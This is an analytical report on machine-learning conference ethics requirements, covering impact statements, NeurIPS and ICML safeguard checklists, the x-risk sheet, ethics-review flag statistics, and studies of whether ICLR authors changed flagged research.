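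OpenAI also had staff for this work, and some of the paper's 31 authors worked specifically on its ethical analysis. Other research groups under the same rule typically wrote a paragraph. OpenAI would probably have studied misuse anyway, but the rule may have encouraged the researchers to include more of the bias and energy analysis in the paper. The dates alone don't show how much effect the rule had.

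The four reviewers valued the work, but none asked for another safety test. One wrote in NeurIPS's *Review 1* (2020) that the impact section could be a great NeurIPS paper in itself. Another wanted more of the ethics discussion in the main text, even if some experimental results had to move to the appendix. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarised the case for acceptance, raised the danger of malicious use and said the paper had dealt with it thoroughly.

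### How the safeguards question works

The NeurIPS checklist question on safeguards applies only to releases with a high risk of misuse, and Goldberg and colleagues reproduce the same wording from 2024. NeurIPS's examples of safeguards vary greatly in strength, since a fraudster can ignore usage guidelines but would have to get around access restrictions.

Authors decide for themselves whether their release is high-risk. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) includes the checklist's instructions, which state that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In the general instructions, "NA" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, but in the guidance on safeguards it means that the paper poses no such risks. Authors who never looked for risks could therefore give the same answer as those who looked and found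 none.

Two biology papers from 2026 show the range of cases an "n/a" can cover. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* released a trained model, but explained that it analyses gene activity in cells and does not design biological sequences. This is a plausible reason to expect little misuse, though the paper cites no test. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* is about AI agents that do design biological molecules. Its one-sentence justification states that the paper releases no new data or models "with potential societal concerns".

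The third, *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), presents a method for designing molecules with existing models. Its researchers answered "n/a" because they were not releasing a new pretrained model or a scraped dataset. But they promised that documentation for any released code would call for expert review and biosafety screening before experimental use. A count of the answers would not include this proposed safeguard. The question also has a gap, because a method can make existing models more capable even if its researchers release no new model.

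The other answers are also hard to count. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) answers "yes" and refers readers to an appendix on releasing data. *ChartCards* answers "no", on the grounds that the data and models are already public and carry no risk of serious misuse. Under NeurIPS's definition, the answer should have been "n/a".

Even a detailed "yes" on the checklist doesn't show that the safeguard works. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reports that most of this material comes from open-source models. Perpetrators use simple graphical tools to retrain those models and remove their protections. A research group could describe a safety filter in its answer without testing whether such retraining would remove it.

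### A worksheet on catastrophic risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a much more demanding form in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Their 15-question "x-risk sheet" covers existential risks, which they define as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Authors explain how their work is meant to reduce these risks, which dangers it affects directly or indirectly, and how it might one day prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as relying on human experts to supervise a system.

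In another set of questions, on the balance between safety and capability, authors have to explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and then name a way it could hasten those capabilities or x-risks. The second question is harder to evade than the NeurIPS question on impacts because it presupposes a drawback. In one worked example, Hendrycks and Mazeika assessed a paper on training image classifiers to resist inputs designed to fool them. They answered that the method reduced accuracy on ordinary images and so did not advance capabilities, but acknowledged that related techniques had improved language models.

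Some researchers have used the sheet. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), about learning from specialists' feedback, acknowledges that its techniques might contribute to capability gains. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) and *Representation Engineering* (2023) also include completed sheets. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers "not applicable" on direct effects because its tests detect unsafe systems but don't make systems safe. *HarmBench* (2024), which presents a standard set of tests for harmful behavior, warns that better testing tools could make AI more reliable and so encourage companies to give it more autonomy.

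All five are safety papers, which fits the sheet's purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote two of them, *Representation Engineering* and *HarmBench*, designed the sheet for safety research. A question about how the work improves safety more than capability makes little sense for a paper whose aim is a more capable model. Researchers could also win money for this kind of analysis, since the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in awards to those who adequately explained how their work related to x-risk.

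A researcher can complete the whole sheet with arguments alone, without testing anything. Adopting it for capability papers would probably make risk disclosure more thorough, but safety evaluations would need a separate requirement.

### Counts from model releases

The available counts cover companies' model releases. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) examined the 50 language models ranked highest on a popular public leaderboard in July 2024. These came from 29 releases, and developers reported at least one quantitative safety evaluation for 16 of them (55 percent). The other 13 included the top-ranked model, GPT-4o, whose release post mentioned safety measures but gave no test results.

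The 55 percent figure is generous. The most widely used public test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a test of capability. For 11 of the 16 releases, developers used undisclosed data, so outsiders cannot check the results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes similar gaps. DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation, and Alibaba's for Qwen-2 had only a cursory one, done with the model's safeguards in place. Such a test shows how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do if someone removed them.

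*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, looking for evaluations in seven areas, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact, both of which the GPT-3 paper had covered. Outside evaluators assessed bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. The study excluded areas such as biosecurity, so it does not show whether safety testing as a whole declined.

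*SafetyPrompts* lists 144 public datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. More of them appeared in 2023 than in any earlier year, and still more in 2024. Thirty-three were published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Safety evaluation has clearly grown as a research subject at these conferences, but the datasets don't show whether researchers who publish capability papers test their own models for safety.

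The release counts are weak evidence of the effect of conference rules, because companies can announce a model in a blog post or technical report without conference approval. The closest figure for conference papers is that 2.2 percent of sampled 2021 impact statements described a mitigation the authors had carried out, but this measures safeguards, not tests.

### Other reasons to test for safety

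Companies now have their own safety policies. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk uses, and Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of bioweapons-related requests. Researchers at these companies may include a safety test in a conference paper because their employer had already run it for the model's release.

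Customers and regulators also influence whether developers publish safety evaluations. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave social-impact disclosures low priority unless these helped customers adopt a product or were needed for compliance. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026, so it cannot explain evaluations published in 2024. It also does not cover a typical university group. A rise in evaluations from 2026 that was confined to large companies' papers would suggest that the law was responsible, while a rise among university authors at one conference just after that conference changed its rules would suggest that the rule change was.

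### A study that could isolate the effect

No published study separates the effect of conference rules from these other causes. Researchers could do so by comparing ICML papers from before and after it made the statement compulsory in 2024 with NeurIPS papers from the same years.

A researcher could draw 300 accepted capability papers at random from each conference for each year from 2022 to 2025, or 2,400 in total. The sample should cover work that could lead directly to misuse or serious failure, such as generating text, images, voices or code, designing molecules, and controlling robots. It should have the same mix of fields and of company and university authors each year.

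Someone would first remove the impact statement, the checklist and any sign of the conference or year from each paper. Two people would then read the rest, including the appendices. They would record a safety evaluation only if the paper named a harm, dangerous failure or misuse, described a test for it on the paper's own model or method, and reported a result. They would not count ordinary accuracy figures or results cited from other papers. They would record named risks, proposed safeguards and implemented safeguards separately. Another reader would check the removed passages for tests reported nowhere else, because the GPT-3 paper's bias tests were in its impact statement.

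The main outcome would be the change in the share of papers with a safety evaluation at ICML from 2022–2023 to 2024–2025, minus the change at NeurIPS. If the share rose from 10 to 18 percent at ICML and from 10 to 16 percent at NeurIPS, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. With shares near 10 percent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the study could detect a large effect but not one this small.

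The estimate would include the effect of ICML's new ethics review. To separate that effect from the requirement's, the researcher could compare the submitted and final versions of papers where both are public, and exclude evaluations added during review. Authors who submit to both conferences could also carry habits from ICML to NeurIPS, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A conference could avoid much of this by randomly choosing which research groups to ask for a safety test, provided it told them months before the deadline, while they could still run one.

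## How ethics reviewers select papers and what they ask for

From 2021 to 2024, NeurIPS sent roughly 3 to 5 percent of submissions to ethics review each year. It has reported only a handful of rejections on ethical grounds, most of them in 2020. Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on which reviewers it got. Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to write more about a problem.

### From flag to decision

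An ethics review usually starts with a checkbox on the technical review form. In 2021, a NeurIPS reviewer who ticked it could also select the expertise needed to judge the paper, such as privacy or legal compliance. An algorithm then matched the paper with two ethics reviewers, who joined the discussion with the authors and the technical reviewers. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many of them from outside machine learning. Of these, 92 knew about discrimination and bias, a concern in 34 flagged papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, a concern in 28.

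Ethics reviewers have little time, because they can't start until someone has flagged a paper. In 2024, NeurIPS gave them ten days for the main track. In 2026, it gave them two weeks, from 6 to 20 July, plus an emergency period for late requests until 13 August. Bengio and colleagues found that the pointers in authors' checklists were not enough to judge whether a paper dealt properly with an ethical issue, so ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper.

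For most papers, the area chair then weighs the ethics reviews along with the technical ones. In 2021, the ethics review chairs and program chairs took over the few serious cases and could accept the paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes. As Liu and colleagues point out, only a conditional acceptance requires someone to check that authors have followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations before the paper is accepted. In all other cases, NeurIPS relies on authors to do what they promised.

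ICML reviewers also flag papers with a checkbox. The 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has optional fields for the expertise needed and an explanation of the concern. Flags for plagiarism or fraud go directly to the program chairs rather than the ethics reviewers.

ICML has also weakened the standard ethics reviewers use to judge papers. In 2024, ICML told authors whose work was directly connected to human rights issues, such as weapons research, to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks. Under the current rules, authors "may also suggest" such recommendations where appropriate.

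### Results by year

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,400 | Not published; 13 reviewed | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 (4.4% or 4.6%) | 128 | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
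| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.77%) | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.48%) | 377 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | 641 | None |

(The figures for 2021 and 2025 cover the main track only. Those for 2022 to 2024 include the datasets and benchmarks track.)

In 2020, ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that had already received strong technical reviews, according to the program chairs' account quoted by computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The chairs rejected four of the 13 papers reviewed and conditionally accepted seven. Some authors had to revise their impact statement thoroughly, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

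In 2021, NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers it was likely to reject anyway, so that all the authors could learn from the feedback. The rejection rate among reviewed papers fell from four in 13 in 2020 to one in 265 in 2021, partly because NeurIPS reviewed many more papers. Counting papers gives a fairer comparison, since the number of submissions was similar in both years. NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds or conditionally accepted 11 papers in 2020 and nine in 2021, though outright rejections fell from four to one.

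All eight conditionally accepted papers from 2021 met their conditions and were published. The chairs rejected a ninth paper because they thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. The datasets track, new that year, joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and NeurIPS rejected one partly over ethical concerns.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track. Nobody had specified the type of concern for 115 of them, and when the ethics chairs read those 115, they found no apparent ethical issue in 103. At least 24.6 percent of the 419 papers were therefore flagged needlessly. The share may be higher, since the chairs did not report a similar check of the other 304. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs confirmed an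 issue in 31 of 81 flagged papers and considered 25 of these serious and four severe. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the four severe cases but did not report what the track chairs decided.

A year later, NeurIPS gave different totals for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues had counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in all. The later count, labelled preliminary, was 362 and 112, or 474 in all. Moving papers between tracks would not change the total, so it cannot explain the whole difference. The 419 may include papers that the chairs found by keyword search. The 112 may count confirmed cases in the datasets track twice, since it equals the 81 flagged papers plus the 31 confirmed cases. NeurIPS has not explained the difference, but the share of flagged papers fell in 2023 whichever total is right.

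The share may have fallen simply because main-track reviewers now had to name an area of concern, which could have deterred careless flags. The 2023 ethics chairs instead took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By that reasoning, researchers would have become less serious in 2024, when the share rose to its highest published level.

The chairs also reported that the share of flagged main-track papers flagged for discrimination and bias had nearly tripled, from 13.0 to 33.7 percent. They appear to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. Using the 2023 total, the share is 30.9 percent, about 2.4 times the 2022 share. Some of this increase must come from the new form, since in 2022 reviewers gave no area for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for another 38.

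By 2024, NeurIPS had slightly too many flagged papers for its ethics reviewers to give each one two reviews. NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers and 377 ethics reviewers, each asked to review up to five papers, for a maximum of 1,885 reviews. NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers but no number of flagged papers, and the program chairs did not mention ethics flags in their account of that year's reviewing. NeurIPS appears to have published no outcomes for 2026, and ICML appears to have published no counts of flags or outcomes for any year.

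Flags have also become much more common at ICLR, where reviews are public. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. ICLR grew over the same period, so the rise overstates any change in reviewers' behavior.

### Would another committee flag the same papers?

An experiment at NeurIPS 2021 gives the best evidence of how reliable ethics flags are. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*) gave a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees without telling either committee. Among the 882 papers still under review when authors received their initial reviews, reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were flagged on both.

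If the 23 flags on original copies had been unrelated to the 22 on duplicates, only about 0.6 of the 882 papers would be expected to have both copies flagged (23 × 22 ÷ 882). An overlap of three or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. When one copy was flagged, the other had about a 13 percent chance of a flag, compared with about 2.5 percent overall.

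Agreement between the two committees was still low. At least one committee flagged 42 of the papers, but both flagged only three of them. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.11 for ethics flags and about 0.35 for decisions to accept or reject.

The committees differed partly because flags are rare, and people find it hard to agree on rare cases. They did no better at agreeing on the most outstanding papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other chose 25, with only three in common. The committees' flags also overlapped on only three papers, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the measured agreement.

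These numbers could arise because committees miss most problems or because they mostly flag papers without one. Suppose that 132 of the 882 papers had a problem worth flagging, and that each committee noticed one problem in six. Each would flag 22 papers, with three or four in common, and most papers with a problem would never reach an ethics reviewer. Now suppose that only six papers had a problem, and that each committee caught about 70 percent of them and flagged another 18 papers without good reason. Each would again flag about 22 papers, with about three in common, but most ethics reviews would be unnecessary.

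A flag was usually one person's judgment. Bengio and colleagues report that only eight of 9,122 submissions were flagged by more than one reviewer. A paper on face generation might go to three reviewers who work in that area and see nothing unusual in it, or to one who has just read about deepfakes and is more likely to flag it.

### Needless flags and missed papers

In 2021, NeurIPS flagged some papers needlessly and missed others that needed ethics review. Two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers. They agreed that about 35 percent had no ethical issue and disagreed on another 26 percent. Both apparently saw an issue in the remaining 39 percent. If they had answered at random, with the same overall number of yeses and noes, they would have disagreed on about half the papers, so they shared some idea of what counts as an ethical problem.

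The ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether authors had dealt with the issue. For 82 percent of the 202 papers, at least one ethics reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged it. In 43 percent of those cases, the other thought the authors had done so adequately. Yet for 35 percent of the papers, both reviewers found no issue. The 82 and 35 percent add up to 117 percent, so for at least 17 percent of the papers, someone must have reported both that there was no issue and that the authors had failed to acknowledge it. Some ethics reviewers may have found the form confusing.

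Technical reviewers sometimes flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake even though it was outside the scope of ethics review.

Late in the process, the program chairs searched submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed. Some used datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons, and others were about surveillance or generating faces and voices. Luccioni and colleagues describe a similar search in 2022. Neither team published how many papers its search found, so the share that reviewers missed is unknown. A keyword search can find the name of a withdrawn dataset, but it is little help when a paper doesn't mention that nobody asked the participants for consent.

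Some conferences screen flagged papers before recruiting ethics reviewers. In 2023, ICLR's program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and passed only some to an ethics committee. At the language-processing conference ACL, reviewers flagged 391 papers in 2024, and 75 of them needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Of the 56 papers with a reported decision, only one had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones and four received a recommendation to reject. Screening seems to have prevented most needless reviews, but it can't catch problems in papers that nobody flagged.

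Clearer questions might help reviewers flag some of the papers they would otherwise miss. NAACL (2021), a language research conference, gave technical reviewers a set of ethics questions and asked them to explain each flag briefly. They flagged 8 percent of main-track papers, compared with 2.9 percent at NeurIPS that year. Language research often uses text written by people or data labelled by them, so the difference may be due to the subject as much as the questions.

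### What ethics reviewers asked authors to do

Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. They sorted the reviews by what the reviewer recommended, and a review could fall into several categories.

| Recommendation | Reviews | Share of 96 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify or discuss an ethical issue | 49 | 51% | Discuss possible applications of a general method and their effects on society |
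| Mitigate a harm | 26 | 27.1% | Document new datasets so that others can use them ethically |
| Add material | 64 | 66.7% | State whether an oversight board reviewed a study of human subjects |
| Remove material | 6 | 6.3% | Drop experiments that predict whether people are attractive |

One ethics reviewer told authors they did not have to "fix" two concerns but should explain how the concerns affected the value of their model. Requests like this can make a paper more honest without changing the research.

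Even the figure for mitigation overstates how often ethics reviewers wanted such a change, because Liu and colleagues included requests only to discuss a mitigation. For a paper on a privacy attack, an ethics reviewer wrote that the authors would ideally have a defense ready, but that a fuller discussion of possible protections would be enough. A few requests went further. One ethics reviewer asked how a method performed on different people in a dataset of faces, since the paper reported results only for the whole dataset and for some unrepresentative examples. This comes close to a request for a safety evaluation, although Liu and colleagues did not count such requests separately.

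Ethics reviewers rarely asked for something to be removed, but these requests more often affected the research. One reviewer objected to the use of 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The authors said they had used it because an earlier paper had, and agreed to replace it. This meant running experiments on a different dataset, which is far more work than adding a paragraph about the old one.

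Ethics reviewers disagreed about how much to expect of authors when a problem was common across their field. One did not want to hold a single team responsible for using two questionable but established image datasets. Another was dissatisfied when authors answered criticism of how much data their method needed by saying, in effect, that every other method had the same problem. Authors who build on common datasets and methods could therefore get quite different advice depending on who reviewed them.

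Authors replied to 56 of the 96 ethics reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. They replied before NeurIPS had decided on their papers, when it was in their interest to be agreeable. In 15 of the replies they also pointed to benefits of their work, such as better video calls in noisy places.

The sample leaves out most of the papers that received ethics reviews. The reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether ethics reviewers asked their authors for more drastic changes. Those authors seem to have been less responsive. Bengio and colleagues counted 452 ethics reviews, of which 140 received a reply. Outside the public sample, 84 of 356 reviews received one, or about 24 percent, compared with 58 percent within it. Some authors may not have replied because their technical reviews were so poor that they expected a rejection.

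NeurIPS accepted only 16 percent of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. Some reviewers flagged papers they already disliked, so this gap doesn't show that the flags hurt a paper's chances. The study by Liu and colleagues would be harder to repeat now, because authors decide whether to make the ethics reviews of their accepted papers public. In 2021, NeurIPS published the ethics reviews of all accepted papers.

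### Education or sanctions

Bengio and colleagues described the ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and wanted them to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Luccioni and colleagues also preferred guidance to penalties, partly because laws, ethical standards and access to ethics boards vary between countries. NeurIPS rejected a few papers for gross violations, and their authors received detailed guidance, references to relevant work and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

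Others argue that rules without sanctions change little. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to reject papers that failed to discuss harms, and Prunkl and colleagues called for incentives to take the impact requirement seriously. Nishi and colleagues add that reviewers lose their leverage once a paper is rejected, and found that authors seldom changed the research afterward.

Authors face little pressure over ethics even before the decision. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics scored the paper higher than the others did. An author who wants a paper accepted therefore has good reason to spend the response period on the technical objections.

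Authors met the conditions in all eight of the conditional acceptances in 2021, which supports the case for sanctions. But the chairs set conditions only when they thought the authors could meet them in the weeks before the final deadline. Conditional acceptance seems to work for replacing a dataset or documenting consent, though it has not been tested on requests that would take months.

Penalties can also encourage authors to do the minimum. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports interviews with people involved in computer security conferences, some of which now require an ethics section and can reject papers without review if they lack one. One program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Another senior researcher expected strict enforcement to lead authors to write only what was required, perhaps with a language model, much as complicated password rules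 lead people to reuse weak passwords. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the objection is plausible because conferences can check whether a section exists far more easily than whether its author thought about it.

Fairness is a more serious difficulty. Fortnow accepted that a conference might legitimately reject work that violated professional ethics, but worried about reviewers who just disliked a paper's results or research questions. The experiment with duplicate committees adds to this concern, because if NeurIPS had automatically rejected every flagged paper, 39 of the 42 would have been rejected on the basis of a flag from only one of the two committees. Penalties would be less arbitrary if they followed only after two ethics reviewers and the chairs had examined a paper, but similar papers that nobody flagged would still escape them.

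Conferences also have options between giving advice and rejecting a paper. In 2015, the networking conference SIGCOMM published a study of internet censorship that had tested access to websites through thousands of people's browsers without those people's knowledge. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the program committee debated the paper at length and printed a statement about the ethical controversy at the top of the paper.

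Printed warnings and conditional acceptances don't affect authors whose papers are rejected, and most authors with flagged papers in 2021 had them rejected. Nishi and colleagues propose that such authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about the flag, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reconsider the issue without being bound by the earlier verdict. Authors would have to address concerns they could otherwise ignore, and those flagged without good reason could object.

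## Whether authors change their research

Authors seldom appear to change their research after an ethics flag. Researchers could trace only a quarter of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or authors had withdrawn. Of those 446 papers, 76 (17 percent) had a relevant change in methods or procedures, and it is unclear how many of these changes happened because of the flag. The only evidence that writing an impact statement changed anyone's later work is a few personal accounts.

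### Following flagged papers to their next version

Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged, all from 2022 or later because the 2021 data had no public flags. They left out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted and searched for later public versions of the other 1,857.

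Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, for the authors' surnames, variants of the title and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair of papers, and judged 446 to be later versions of the same project.

For each pair of versions, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant passages. They counted a research change only if the authors had altered their methods (data, models, evaluations or experimental design) or their procedures (such as consent, data access, release or oversight). For example, if a reviewer objected that a dataset contained people's names, deleting the names would count as a research change, but adding a sentence about privacy would only be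 a change in wording.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share of 446 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In the 76 papers with research changes, authors added safety evaluations, leakage checks or new workflows for annotating data. They also introduced consent or ethics board review, removed identifying details, or changed how they released data. Nishi and colleagues did not report how common each change was. Evaluations count as methods, so at most 62 papers, or 14 percent of those traced, gained a safety evaluation.

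### Concessions during review

To find out why authors did or did not change their research, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. The authors had apparently changed the research in 11 papers, had not changed it in eight, and had already been following the practice in question in six.

Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but later versions of their papers left out some of those concessions. In several cases, authors treated the criticism as a dispute about their discipline's conventions or the background a reader needs. Nishi and colleagues concluded that authors make concessions while reviewers can still raise their scores, and drop those concessions once a rejection removes that incentive.

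Authors have good reason to try to win over reviewers. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), ICLR accepted 55.7 percent of the 2025 papers whose average rating rose after the authors replied, and only 7.8 percent of those whose rating stayed the same. Papers in the first group started with higher ratings (5.21 against 4.30), so the replies do not explain the whole gap.

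It is harder to say how common broken promises are, because Nishi and colleagues did not count them. They picked the 25 papers for variety, so even a count would not give a rate for flagged papers in general. Authors may also drop a concession for honest reasons, such as deciding later that the reviewer was wrong.

The researchers also invited 25 authors to 30-minute interviews, and three accepted. One described adding "another table" and "more metrics", and said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

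The remaining author accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but thought the central one was about presentation. Yet this author's team had cut material and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, which is a lot of new research. The published excerpts don't show whether an ethical or a technical objection prompted the new annotation. Either way, authors who describe their revisions as editorial may also have changed their research.

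### What the 17 percent can and cannot show

Nishi and colleagues took the low rate of research changes as evidence that flags rarely influence research. Their study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so it cannot show how often authors would have made the same changes without a flag. The flags achieved almost nothing if 15 percent of similar unflagged papers underwent such changes, but they had a substantial effect on a minority of projects if only 2 percent did.

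Studies of other fields don't supply a usable baseline. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies that seem to contradict each other. In dermatology, 82 percent of 101 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere incorporated at least one of the original reviewers' suggestions. In chemistry, authors published 94 percent of 1,021 rejected manuscripts elsewhere more or less unchanged. The dermatology researchers counted any suggestion, however small, which probably explains much of the difference.

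*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) compared the text of rejected ICLR papers with their published versions to study bias in acceptance decisions. It did not look at ethics flags, and a measure of text similarity can't distinguish a new experiment from a rewritten introduction.

Inconsistent ethics flagging could help fill this gap. Two committees often disagree about which papers to flag, so ICLR's records probably contain many unflagged papers with the same problems as flagged ones, such as the use of a withdrawn dataset. A researcher could match papers from the two groups and compare how often their authors changed the research. The comparison would be close to an experiment if chance largely determined which papers received a flag.

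The 17 percent figure also counts papers whose flags may not have needed a response. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers agreed that about 35 percent of flagged papers had no ethical issue. If the same was true of the 446 ICLR papers, about 290 had something to fix. If all 76 changes were made to those papers, the rate would be 26 percent.

Finally, the coding is uncertain. Four researchers labelled the papers and met regularly to calibrate their judgments, but they published no measure of how often they agreed. A change in wording can be hard to tell from a change in research, since a new paragraph about consent might describe a new procedure or an old one that the authors had forgotten to mention. If one in ten of the 370 papers coded as having no research change did have one, the rate would rise from 17 to 25 percent. If coders mistook existing practices for new ones, the rate would fall.

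### The papers nobody could trace

Nishi and colleagues found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 papers (76 percent). Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be a bigger effect than most of the changes the study recorded. The researchers acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect of flags by missing such cases.

Their search relied on similar titles, abstracts and author lists, so it was also most likely to miss the projects that had changed most. Casnici and colleagues likewise could not trace 273 of the 456 manuscripts rejected by a social simulation journal, and thought that authors had changed some of them beyond recognition.

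The possible range is therefore very wide.

| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced papers | Papers changed or abandoned | Share of 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors neither changed nor abandoned any of them | 76 | 4% |
| Authors changed them as often as the traced papers | 316 | 17% |
| Authors changed or abandoned all of them | 1,487 | 80% |

Including the 641 accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes before publication, widens the range to 3 to 85 percent of all 2,498 flagged papers. These figures count changes and abandoned projects from any cause, so the flags may have caused fewer than 76 of them, or even none.

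Figures on how often rejected ICLR papers reappear elsewhere could narrow the range, but they conflict. Huang (2026) reports in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that 71.2 percent of 24,900 rejected submissions never reappeared on a preprint server or in any other indexed venue. At that rate, 1,322 of the 1,857 flagged papers would never have reappeared even without a flag, only 89 fewer than the actual number.

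Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found a later record for 70.2 percent of the rejected papers they studied. At that rate, only about 553 flagged papers should lack a later record, which leaves 858 unexplained. Their sample included only papers that had come close to acceptance, which authors are probably more likely to publish. The two teams also matched papers in different ways.

Many of the untraced papers may not be published yet, or may be missing from the OpenAlex catalogue. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 date from 2026, so those authors had only months to publish again. Huang chose Semantic Scholar instead because it covers machine learning preprints more completely.

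Criticism from reviewers sometimes stops a paper from ever being published. In *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience*, a researcher outside AI gives a rare account of 47 rejected manuscripts from one career. Nine were never published, six of them because reviewers found flaws in the methods that could not be fixed. An ethical flaw such as missing consent can be just as hard to repair afterwards, but nobody has asked the researchers behind the untraced ICLR papers why they stopped.

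### Whether writing a statement changes later work

All of this evidence concerns ethics flags. A flag comes at a known moment, so researchers can compare a paper before and after it. Authors write an impact statement before they submit, so any change it prompted would already be in the first version that reviewers saw. In addition, Nishi and colleagues studied only papers that someone had objected to, whereas NeurIPS required a statement from everyone in 2020. Their results therefore can't show whether impact statements work.

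To test whether a statement affects later research, someone would have to track what its author works on next. No one appears to have done this systematically. The collection of 2020 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues published would be a good starting point. A researcher could check, for example, whether authors who warned about surveillance were less likely to keep working on tracking people than researchers who wrote similar papers in 2019.

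The closest thing to a direct account comes from computer security. One of the 20 researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* had written a compulsory ethics section for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. The researcher recalled thinking "more about ethics than I did for any other conference" and now uses that reflection as a baseline for later papers. More than half of the interviewees said such sections helped them reflect.

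One researcher described carrying over a way of thinking to later work, which is some evidence that a requirement's effect can outlast the paper it applied to. However, the researcher did not mention choosing a different experiment or topic. Two junior interviewees had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section, which is unlikely to influence their next projects. People who agree to be interviewed about ethics are also probably more interested in it than most.

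Computer scientists told Do and colleagues about projects they had adjusted or dropped. None of the cases described in detail began with a conference form.

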